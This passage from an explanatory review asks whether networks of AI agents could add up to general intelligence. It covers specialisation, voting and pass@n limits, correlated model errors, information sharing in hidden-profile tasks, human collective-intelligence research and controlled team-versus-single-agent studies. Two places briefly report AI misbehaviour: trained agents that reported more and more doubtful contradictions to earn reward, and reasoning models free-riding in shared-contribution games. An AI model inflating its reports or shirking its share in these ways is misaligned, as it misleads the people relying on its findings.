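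Giving a model a job title alone seems to add little. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on several datasets with various professional labels and with none, and found that the labels brought no improvement. Adding a role-specific tool helped only when the tool constrained how the model worked, and on one dataset the tool led the model towards information it couldn't use. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, but a more capable model would presumably need the label even less.

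Focused instructions can still give specialists an advantage. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid against one another for control of financial research tasks. The researchers added a generalist with all four of the available tools, expecting that it might take over, but specialists kept winning auctions. The paper attributes this to the generalist's prompt, which had to cover everything from tool formats to accounting checks, while each specialist's prompt concentrated on one problem. The result gives some support to Tomašev and colleagues' example of four agents producing a financial report, because adding an agent with every tool did not make the others redundant. But prompts are easy to copy, so a general agent could load the right specialist's instructions for each step. The company would then need a library of prompts more than a network of agents.

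The case for specialisation is stronger when specialising requires different training. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them. They point to AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein structure through training and design choices made for that problem. They doubt that a system that had to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match a specialist at either. Learning several tasks together can also cause "negative transfer", in which changes that improve performance on one task worsen it on another. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (2025), El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine add that common objections to specialising human workers, such as the suffering that years of repeating one narrow task may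 cause, become arguments for specialising machines, which presumably don't suffer from it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem supports their case less than it may seem to, because it covers all mathematically possible problems, including countless patternless ones that nobody wants to solve, while the tasks people care about have a lot in common. They accept that learning related tasks together can help, and note that some general models contain specialised parts and send each input to the relevant ones. So even if specialisation is better, it might happen inside a single model, leaving less for a network of separate agents to do.

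AlphaFold is still a better example for patchwork AGI than a fine-tuned invoice reader, because it gives a network a capability that its general models may lack, while the invoice reader only reduces costs. To support the hypothesis, specialists like AlphaFold would have to cover the areas where general models remain weak, such as judgement on open-ended work. That will be difficult, because judgement is not a narrow task with a clear measure of success.

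### Integration costs and the pace of adoption

A company will connect two agents only if the link is worth more than it costs to build, secure and maintain. A network of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so 100 agents could have 4,950. If each link costs $20,000 and only 50 are worth that much, companies will build about 1% of the possible links. If the cost falls to $200, thousands of less valuable links may become worthwhile at about the same time, even though none of the agents has improved. The sudden "hyper-adoption" that worries Tomašev and colleagues could happen this way.

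Common standards reduce the cost by replacing custom connections. Connecting each of 20 agents to each of 50 tools separately takes 1,000 connectors, while a shared standard needs only 70, one for each agent and tool. But a standard mainly specifies how agents and tools exchange messages. The company still has to decide what each agent may see and do, and who is responsible when it makes a mistake. In five of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, older systems and their security and compliance rules restricted what the agent could do or where the team could use it.

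Adoption of AI agents could start slowly and speed up later. Tomašev and colleagues compare agents with electricity and information technology, which followed a "productivity J-curve". Companies had to reorganise their work and buy supporting equipment before they saw much benefit, so measured productivity dipped and then rose.

Data suggests that the network of agents was still sparse in early 2026. In the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, only 8% of deployed agents mainly served other software, and the rest served people. Datadog found that 59% of requests to agent applications involved a single call to a service, while 18% involved three or more.

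Cheaper connections between agents should make the network denser, but cheaper general models reduce the need for a network, since a company has no reason to hire an outside agent for work that its own agent can do. The connections most likely to survive are those that provide something a better model can't replace, such as private records, laboratory equipment or the legal authority to approve a payment.

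## How a group of agents can do what no member can

A group of agents can outperform a single agent because its members have different skills or information, make several attempts at the same problem, or check one another's work. A group also tends to use far more computation than a single agent, so a fair test has to separate these advantages from the effect of the extra computation.

### Complementary skills

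Bachrach and Rosenschein (2008), in *Coalitional Skill Games*, modelled the simplest case, a task that needs several skills which no single agent has. Each agent a has a set of skills S(a), and each task t requires a set of skills S(t). A coalition C, which can be any group of agents, has every skill that at least one member has:

S(C) = the union of S(a) over all agents a in C

A coalition C can do task t if its members' skills together cover the task's requirements, S(t) ⊆ S(C). The coalition's value depends only on which tasks it can do.

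Suppose agent A can search and knows law, agent B can write code and do statistics, and agent C can search and knows chemistry. A sales forecast needs search and statistics. A patent application for a new compound needs law and chemistry. Control software for a regulated chemical plant needs code, law and chemistry. No agent can do any of these tasks alone. B can make the forecast with either A or C, and A and C can write the patent application together, but the software needs all three agents. If each task is worth one point, a single agent scores zero, any pair scores one and the trio scores three.

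Kalesha Bullard, a research scientist at DeepMind, applied this model to AI in her talk *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* (2025). In this model, a patchwork AGI is a coalition whose members together have the skills for every task that people can routinely do, although no single member has them all. If every agent lacks a skill, adding more of these agents doesn't supply it. Judgement on open-ended work may be one such skill.

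Bachrach and Rosenschein proved that adding an agent never lowers a coalition's value, because a new member can only add skills. Their model assumes that cooperation takes no resources and always works. Even so, one big team isn't always best, since separate teams can do separate tasks. Bullard wanted to divide agents into the teams that make the best use of their skills, and suggested subtracting a safety penalty so that designers could trade some capability for less risk. *Coalitional Structure Generation in Skill Games* shows that finding the best division can be computationally hard.

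In the model, an agent also either has a skill or lacks it. In *An efficient vector-based representation for coalitional games*, Tran-Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues instead give each agent a level in each skill and each goal a minimum level. This is more realistic, but several agents' levels don't always add up to a higher one. Ten people can lift a piano that none of them could lift alone, but ten average chess players working together won't play as well as a grandmaster.

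### Several attempts and a choice between them

Agents with identical skills can still help by making separate attempts. If each agent solves a problem with probability p, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Pass@n is the chance that at least one succeeds:

pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3 and five attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83.

The group still has to pick out the right answer. No method of choosing can beat pass@n, and the proof is short:

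1. Each of the n agents answers without seeing the others' work.
2. A selection rule commits to one of the n answers.
3. If all n answers are wrong, the chosen answer is wrong too.
4. The rule can therefore be right only when at least one answer is right, which happens with probability pass@n.
5. This is true of every question, so it is also true of the average over all questions.

The proof holds whether the rule is a vote or an expert judge who reads all the reasoning. To beat pass@n, a group must sometimes get the right answer when every independent attempt would have failed.

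Voting often does much worse than pass@n. Suppose p is 0.3 and every agent that fails gives the same wrong answer. The vote is then right only if at least three of the five agents are right, which happens 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a single agent.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

The figure of 0.83 assumes that the model has a 30% chance of solving each question. A model that always solves three questions in ten and never solves the other seven has the same average, but five copies of it still solve only 30%. Real models fall between these two cases. Copies share the same training and differ only in the random choices they make while generating text, so a misconception learned in training tends to recur across them.

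Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, express the loss as an effective team size,

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0.5, 30 agents are worth slightly less than two independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested teams of up to 30 copies of 13 small open models. On school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one agent was right rose from 34% with one agent to 54% with 30, but voting captured almost none of that gain, because it settles on the model's most common answer. Most of the models had to answer before reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. Averaging did little for rough numerical estimates. About 87% of the squared error came from biases that all copies of a model shared, and averaging cannot remove a shared bias.

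Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern has continued, the leading models of late 2026 may share even more of their mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of 568 forecasting questions, found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

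*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models' errors are too correlated depends on how much overlap one would expect from independent models. Many models get the same questions wrong partly because those questions are hard. But shared errors make a vote less useful whatever their cause. On 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

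### Checking by others

A good checker can recover some of what a vote misses. Suppose an agent keeps trying until a checker accepts its answer. If the checker accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, then with enough attempts the chance that an accepted answer is right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If an agent answers correctly 30% of the time, a checker that accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones raises accuracy among the accepted answers to 79%. If the checker shares the agent's misconceptions and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, that accuracy reaches only 39%.

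Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured this gain across 37 models and nine sets of problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in another model family, and the gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. The gain was largest in mathematics and logic. A network of varied agents therefore has an advantage over copies of one model, but mainly on work where mistakes are easy to recognise.

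Agents can also check each step instead of the finished answer. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps will probably fail within the first hundred or so. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, into tiny steps and had several agents vote on each one. It completed more than a million steps without an error. If independent agents with that 1% error rate each tried the whole puzzle, almost certainly all of them would fail, so pass@n would be close to zero. The system could beat pass@n because it combined steps from many agents instead of choosing among complete attempts. The method needs a task that can be divided into small steps with clear right answers, which is rarely possible for open-ended work.

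### Information that only some agents hold

Suppose five agents each hold two digits of a ten-digit code. Alone, an agent has one chance in 100 million of guessing the other eight digits, so pass@5 is about one in 20 million. More attempts would barely help, but if each agent sends its two digits to the others, they all know the code.

When all the agents have the same evidence, their messages can't add any. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let Y be the right answer, X the evidence that everyone has, P the agents' private evidence and M all their messages. Then

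if I(Y; P | X) = 0, then I(Y; M | X) = 0

The reason is that agents' messages can depend only on what they already know and on chance. Discussion can still help an agent that has overlooked something in the evidence, but so can more time to think alone. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) reaches a related result for agents that treat each colleague's answer as evidence. In this model, debate can change an individual agent's belief, but the average belief in the right answer stays the same.

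Agents often fail to share what only they know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* with HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions in a format that psychologists devised for human groups. In one, four agents must decide whether to evacuate people to North Hill, West City or East Town. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the other two look better. But only one agent knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to West City, and only another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave the road to North Hill.

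Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The agents could reason well enough once they had shared the facts. On 18 of the tasks, requiring every agent to reveal everything it knew at the start raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4% to 93%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17% to 98%. Requiring agents only to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason to doubt the favourite option raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80%. These models are now old, and newer ones may share information more readily.

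Sharing the facts may not be enough for a weak model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Debating groups scored 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while one agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. The agents mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases.

### The equal-budget ladder

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, built a test that separates the benefit of interaction from the benefit of extra computation. They count the tokens a group writes and divide by the average that one independent agent writes. A group that writes 60,000 tokens where one agent would write 10,000 has a budget of six agents. It then has to pass three levels in order:

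- **Level 1:** it is more accurate than one agent.
- **Level 2:** it is more accurate than a majority vote of as many independent agents as its budget would pay for.
- **Level 3:** it is more accurate than those agents' pass@n.

A group at level 3 must have gained something from interaction, since even the best selection among independent answers could not do as well. The table shows results for groups of four copies of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. On HiddenBench, each agent held some of the decisive facts. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and every agent saw the whole question. The margin is the group's accuracy minus pass@n at the same budget.

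| Test and method | Accuracy | Budget, in agents | Margin over pass@n | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench: shared message board | 0.369 | 8.6 | −0.331 | 2 |
| HiddenBench: two-round debate | 0.688 | 8.8 | −0.015 | 2 |
| HiddenBench: forwarding facts | 0.959 | 6.2 | +0.310 | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond: shared message board | 0.909 | 4.2 | −0.039 | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond: two-round debate | 0.899 | 4.2 | −0.049 | 0 |

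Agents did best when they passed on their private facts word for word. In debates they tended to send conclusions based on part of the evidence, and the others adopted those conclusions instead of asking for the missing facts. When all the agents had the same information, none of three established ways of organising them beat a vote with the same budget on any of six benchmarks. He and colleagues also had the 27B model review answers from 9B agents and choose one, which beat the vote on all four benchmarks where they tried it. The reviewer can only select from the agents' answers, so its score cannot exceed their pass@n.

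The group's level 3 result on HiddenBench comes from a comparison with independent agents that each saw only one member's share of the facts. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 0.942, almost the same as the group's 0.959. Splitting up the facts therefore gains little in itself, and the group is useful mainly when the facts' owners will answer questions but won't hand over their records.

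A limit on how much each agent can read has a similar effect. In DocSweep, another test by He and colleagues, the evidence for each answer was spread across many documents, and each agent could take only 12 actions. When three agents divided up the reading and a fourth combined their findings, the group scored 0.930, far above pass@n. But He and colleagues kept only questions that a single agent with this limit nearly always failed, so the result doesn't show how a single agent with a higher limit would do.

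### What messages cost

Every message uses tokens twice, once when an agent writes it and again when others read it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for a debate in which K agents talk for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages. The debate costs as much as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent attempts, where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the agent writes itself. With five agents, three rounds and r at one half, that is 35 attempts. Ten agents would cost 120, because the number of messages to read grows roughly with the square of the group's size.

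He and colleagues count only the tokens that agents write, so their ladder leaves out the cost of reading. Providers usually charge less for reading than for writing, but the omission still favours groups that exchange long messages. Forwarding short facts would probably still do well if the count included reading.

### Identical agents that organise themselves

In another experiment on HiddenBench, He and colleagues let each of four identical agents read only one message, but allowed agents to give their reading allowance to one another. In about a third of the runs with Qwen3.8-27B, one agent collected enough allowance to read everything and became a hub. Allowing transfers raised accuracy from 0.496 to 0.677, and a planning round before the reading raised it to 0.822. The researchers wrote the rule that allowed transfers, but the agents decided whether to form a hub and which agent it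 would be.

Groups that organised themselves used many tokens. Those without a planning round wrote as much as 21 independent agents, about twice as much as a group whose designers had appointed a hub. In the runs that He and colleagues broke down, about two thirds of a self-organising group's tokens went on coordination, such as negotiating transfers and waiting for the hub. The self-organised groups beat a vote but did not clearly beat pass@n. When the same model wrote organising instructions in advance, accuracy reached 0.879 with less than half the tokens, although these groups ran on a slightly smaller set of tasks. An orchestrator, or at least a plan, can therefore save many tokens, even if Tomašev and colleagues are right that a network doesn't need an orchestrator.

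Of the six models that He and colleagues tested, only Qwen3.8-27B formed hubs regularly. One other formed them in fewer than 5% of runs, and the remaining four never did. The experiment did not include the leading closed models, so it does not show whether more capable agents would organise themselves more readily.

### Groups trained on their own output

He and colleagues also tested whether a group could improve by learning from its own messages. Agents discussed 501 training tasks whose facts were split among them, and a program kept the opening messages that stated all of the sender's private facts. The researchers trained the model on those messages, ran the new version as a group and repeated the process. Nobody gave the agents the right answers. On 196 new tasks, groups of a 9B model began 25 percentage points below pass@n. The first trained generation was 3 points below it, and the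 second was 16 points above. A control model that received the second round of training on the original model's messages stayed 3 points below, so the second improvement depended on learning from the better group.

The agents had mostly learned to share information. In a related run with longer debates, a single agent with all the facts was no more accurate after the first round of training, while the group's accuracy rose by 18 points on tasks its members could already solve alone. In this setting, testing only the individual model would have missed most of the improvement.

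Longer runs improved for four to six generations. Groups went from 0.509 to 0.886 on hidden-fact decisions and from 0.613 to 0.950 on planning puzzles with blocks. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards, they went from zero to about 4.5 points out of 25. The planning result is weaker evidence of a group effect, because single agents improved too and fewer answers ran into the length limit. The training also relied on a simulator to test the plans and on the game to supply the score. On the planning puzzles, the gain per generation fell from 30 points to 2, and He and colleagues conclude that to keep improving, a group needs a steady supply of new problems at the edge of its ability.

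Training can also make a group worse if it rewards the wrong thing. In a study by He et al., agents searched software documentation for contradictions. In untrained groups of four, 33% of the contradictions that agents reported were real. Training that rewarded each agent for its own success cut this to 12%, and giving everyone the group's score cut it to 15%, because agents reported more and more doubtful findings. A third method used the Shapley value, which rewards each member for its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could form. Agents that reported the same finding split the credit, and an agent that made a false claim was penalized for it. With this method, 58% of the reported contradictions were real.

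## What research on human groups suggests

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how well people work in groups. Their research suggests that some groups are better than others across many different tasks, and it helps explain why groups often do worse than their members' knowledge and effort should allow. But because everyone in these experiments is already generally intelligent, the research can show how working together helps or hinders people, but not whether general intelligence can arise among members who lack it.

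### A general factor in group performance

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor of intelligence, *g*. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor, *c*, in groups. They randomly assigned 699 people to groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources, then played draughts against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design problem.

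The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. The first factor explained 43% of the variance in the first study and 44% in the second, while the next factor explained 18% and 20%. Arithmetic guarantees part of the first figure. If every pair of k tasks has the same correlation r, the first factor explains this share of the variance:

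(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five tasks, the first factor would explain 20% of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. The average correlation in the first study was 0.28, which raises the share to 42%. When Woolley and colleagues used a method that counts only the variance the tasks have in common, the first factor explained 31% and 35%.

A group's *c* score predicted how well it played draughts, with a correlation of 0.52, but its members' average intelligence did not significantly predict this. Across both studies, *c* had a correlation of only 0.15 with average intelligence and 0.19 with the intelligence of the most intelligent member. It correlated more strongly with social sensitivity (0.26), measured by a test that asks people to judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of the eyes. Groups had lower *c* scores when a few people did most of the talking. Having more women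 raised the score, largely because women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

If these results hold for AI, a developer might gain more by improving how agents work together than by choosing better agents. AI agents mostly communicate in text, but this may not matter much, because *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) found that the eyes test predicted *c* equally well in groups that met online and face to face. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* points out that the test is imperfect because many people score near the maximum.

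### The dispute over the factor

Critics have questioned both whether *c* exists and whether it differs from the intelligence of a group's members. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples and concluded that no general factor explained much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. In *Smart groups of smart people*, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) reported three studies. They found a strong first factor, but members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. This is a correlation of about 0.9, compared with the 0.15 that Woolley and colleagues found. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance and probably reflects differences in the tests, participants or statistical models.

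Woolley's team replied with a meta-analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found a general factor, explaining 44% of the variance. How well members collaborated was about twice as important as their individual skill for predicting *c*, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). But Rowe, Hattie and Munro object in *High-performing teams* (2024) that all 22 studies came from Woolley's team and that the analysis left out other published studies, most of which contradicted it.

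Replications give this objection some weight. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or wholly failed. It estimated a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on a separate group task. Earlier meta-analyses had found almost the same correlation, 0.28, for members' average IQ. But in the five samples where Rowe, Hattie and Hester could test IQ themselves, the correlation was only 0.06. Most of the studies were too small to settle the matter.

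More recent work has moved away from a single factor. Rowe, Hattie and Munro found that two factors fitted their results better, although they tested only 29 groups. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, now favour a hierarchical model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning. Rowe, Hattie and Munro also summarise a review that found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, and several factors for tasks that involved planning, conflict or creativity. If networks of agents behave similarly, high scores on checkable problems would not show that a network is good at open-ended work. Even a strong general factor would show only that some groups are consistently better than others, not that the best groups can do everything.

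### Facts that only one member knows

The earlier tests that split facts among AI agents follow a design called a hidden profile, which comes from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985). Groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each, while all three had four bad points each. When every student read all the information, 83% of groups chose A. In other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of A's good points, a different two for each student. Each group still had all the information between them, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

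Discussion often made matters worse. In one version of the experiment, 61% of students preferred candidate B before discussion and 75% did afterwards, even though the researchers had warned them that others might have different information. The few groups that chose A all began with at least two members who preferred A.

Probability explains part of this effect. Suppose each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p. A fact that all n members know has n chances to come up, as in the formula for pass@n, while a fact that only one member knows has one chance. If p is 0.3, a group of four has a 76% chance of hearing a fact that everyone knows and a 30% chance of hearing one that only one member knows. Stasser and Titus argued that people also tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer. A meta-analysis of 65 studies, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony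 predicts effective information processing*, found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among their members.

People can also choose wrongly after hearing all the facts. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, gave participants part of the evidence, asked for a first choice and then showed them the rest. Many kept their first choice, probably because people look harder for faults in facts that contradict what they believe. Faulmüller and colleagues estimated that almost half of groups would choose wrongly for this reason even if their members shared everything they knew.

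AI agents may be easier to help than people, since in the earlier tests they did far better when they had to reveal their facts at the start. Agents can also exchange whole documents where people would have time only for a summary. But the agents in those tests shared their facts before discussing the options, so the result doesn't show whether they would have changed their minds after committing to one.

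### Lost effort and the Ringelmann effect

In the 1880s the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard men could pull and push, alone and in groups. By his figures, each man in a group of four contributed 77% of what he could manage alone, and each man in a group of eight contributed 49%. Eight men together did the work of about 3.9 men working alone. Seven men, at 56% each, did the same amount, so the eighth man added nothing. This decline in each member's contribution as a group grows is called the Ringelmann effect.

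Some of the loss comes from poor coordination, since people don't all pull at the same moment. The rest comes from reduced effort, or social loafing. In 1974 Alan Ingham and colleagues separated the two by having blindfolded people pull a rope alone while believing that others were pulling behind them. They pulled less hard than when they thought they were alone. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* links loafing to shared responsibility, which means that nobody can single out one member to blame for a failure.

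Coordination losses clearly apply to AI agents too. For example, messaging overhead grows with the square of the number of agents. Loafing is less certain to apply, because agents don't get tired and presumably don't mind doing more than their share. But an agent can still hold back if its training or its reasoning about incentives leads it to. In 2025, Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models became free-riders in games where each player does best by letting the others contribute to something everyone shares.

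### The diversity theorem

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a theorem that people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, an agent starts from some solution to a problem and improves it until it gets stuck. Another agent then continues from there, and the group stops when no member can improve the solution further. The theorem makes these assumptions:

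- There are finitely many solutions and types of agent. All the agents value the solutions in the same way, and one solution is best.
- No agent reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- From every other solution, at least one type of agent can move on.
- One type of agent has the highest average score.
- A random draw can produce any type of agent.

Under these conditions, for some group size and some larger pool of agents, a randomly drawn group beats an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. In the proof, a large enough random group almost certainly contains every type of agent, so it never gets stuck before reaching the best solution. If the pool is also large enough, the group of best individuals almost certainly consists entirely of copies of the best type, which all get stuck in the same places.

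Suppose a problem has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Agent P can get from solution 1 or 2 to solution 4 but gets stuck at 3. Agent Q can get from 3 to 4 but makes no progress from 1 or 2. If all four starting points are equally likely, P scores 3.75 on average and Q scores 2.75. Ten copies of P working together still average 3.75, but P and Q together always score 4.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem mostly restates its assumptions. It assumes that some agent can always make progress, then concludes that a group containing every kind of agent will succeed. The group of "best" agents consists of clones, so the result tells us little about a team of talented people. Thompson also showed that the theorem as published can fail when two solutions are equally good, because agents can pass the problem back and forth.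 Adding the condition that no two solutions have the same value fixes this, but it doesn't address her main objection.

Her point about clones does less damage to the theorem when it is applied to AI, since companies do run many copies of their best model. The theorem gives them a reason to mix models whose weaknesses differ. The assumption that some agent can always make progress is harder to satisfy, because leading models share many errors and may all get stuck at the same point. The agents also have to recognise an improvement, which is difficult on open-ended work.

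### The argument from social evolution

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that past jumps in intelligence were social. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. The paper gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy, and describes the accounting system as "functionally more intelligent than he was".

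They expect AI to continue this sequence through large societies of people and agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. They consider the idea of a single, godlike AI "almost certainly wrong".

Human history supports the view that social organisation can increase what intelligent beings achieve, but it is weaker evidence about which kind of AGI will come first. Humans had little choice but to work together, because nobody could enlarge a human brain or copy one person's knowledge into another. Developers can make a model larger and train it on the writing of millions of people, so one system can absorb much of what human societies had to spread across many minds.

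Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 hold what amount to internal debates, in which different perspectives question and correct one another, and that encouraging these debates improved accuracy. They take this as a sign that intelligence is social even within one model. But if a single model can get the benefits of a debate by itself, there is less need for a network.

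### Riedl's test of coordination

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether AI agents can become more than a collection of individuals. It used a guessing game that other researchers had developed for people. Each agent chooses a number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many others are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

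Agents that think alike do badly in this game. Suppose ten agents' guesses have to add up to 127. If they all guess 12, the total is 120, and if they all guess 13, it is 130. Identical agents could alternate between 12 and 13 forever. To reach 127, some have to guess higher than others, which people usually manage by settling into different roles.

Riedl began with 7,150 games played by groups of three to 15 GPT-4.1 agents. Each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%, a decline like the one in human groups. He then ran 600 games with groups of ten, 200 in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only instructions for the game. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and adjust their own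 guesses to complement them. Following that instruction involves theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking.

To look for coordination, Riedl measured synergy, the information that several things give together but not separately. Suppose two people each toss a coin and win a prize if the coins match. Neither coin alone reveals anything about the prize, but together they determine it. For any two agents, the information that their current guesses A and B give about their next pair of guesses T divides into four parts:

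I(A, B; T) = unique to A + unique to B + redundancy + synergy

Redundancy is information that either agent's guess would give by itself. Riedl sorted the guesses into high and low, calculated the synergy for every pair and took the median for the group. A second test asked whether the group's total error predicts its own future better than the individual guesses do:

S = I(V now; V next) − the sum over all agents of I(X now; V next)

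Here V is the group's error and X is an agent's distance from an equal share of the target. A positive S suggests synergy. A third measure used the guesses of three agents at a time to predict the group's next error, which indicates whether the agents' behaviour relates to the goal. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data, which should contain no real coordination over time.

The results for synergy were mixed. On the first test, 37% of plain groups showed significant synergy, compared with 44% of groups with personas and only 18% of groups that also considered the others. On the second test, 3.5% of individual groups passed a threshold that about 5% should pass by chance, although the combined results were highly significant. The findings also depended on how Riedl sorted the guesses and corrected for trends. With three categories of guess, the groups that considered the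 others were the only ones to show synergy under a stricter correction and the only ones not to show it under a simpler correction.

The evidence was clearer that the prompts changed how agents behaved. Personas made the agents' guesses differ more consistently, and the instruction to consider others increased these differences further. The third measure was reliably above chance only with this instruction, so the agents were both more distinct and better aligned with the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl connects this with research on human teams, which need shared goals as well as different contributions.

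Better coordination did not reliably lead to more wins. GPT-4.1's success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups of each in every condition:

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and considering others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
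| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

All four models did better with personas than without. But adding the instruction to consider others lowered the success rate for three of them. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles. An agent might notice that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, then keep rereading the instructions because it didn't realise that the other agents had changed their guesses. Riedl reduced the problem by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered more than once.

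Neither the choice of personas nor their diversity made a detectable difference. The personas seem to have helped by giving otherwise identical agents a reason to behave differently, not by giving them useful expertise. This may explain why they helped in this game, where simply being different is useful, while job titles did little for GPT-4o mini in the tests described earlier.

The game is hard for a group only because no agent controls the total. A single agent that controlled it could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. A team would have little chance of beating that, and Riedl did not try to show that a team could outperform a single agent.

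## Controlled comparisons of agent teams and single agents

Since late 2025, several studies have tested whether a team of agents does better than one agent with the same model and tools and a similar budget. Teams did much better on some tasks and much worse on others. They generally helped less when the single agent was already good at the task. This matters for patchwork AGI because individual models have improved a lot since Tomašev and colleagues set out the hypothesis.

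### Five architectures and six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), a group from Google and MIT, made the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested five architectures:

- **Single agent:** one agent does all the work and keeps one memory.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator gives work to three agents and checks what they return.
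- **Decentralised:** three agents debate until they agree or run out of rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

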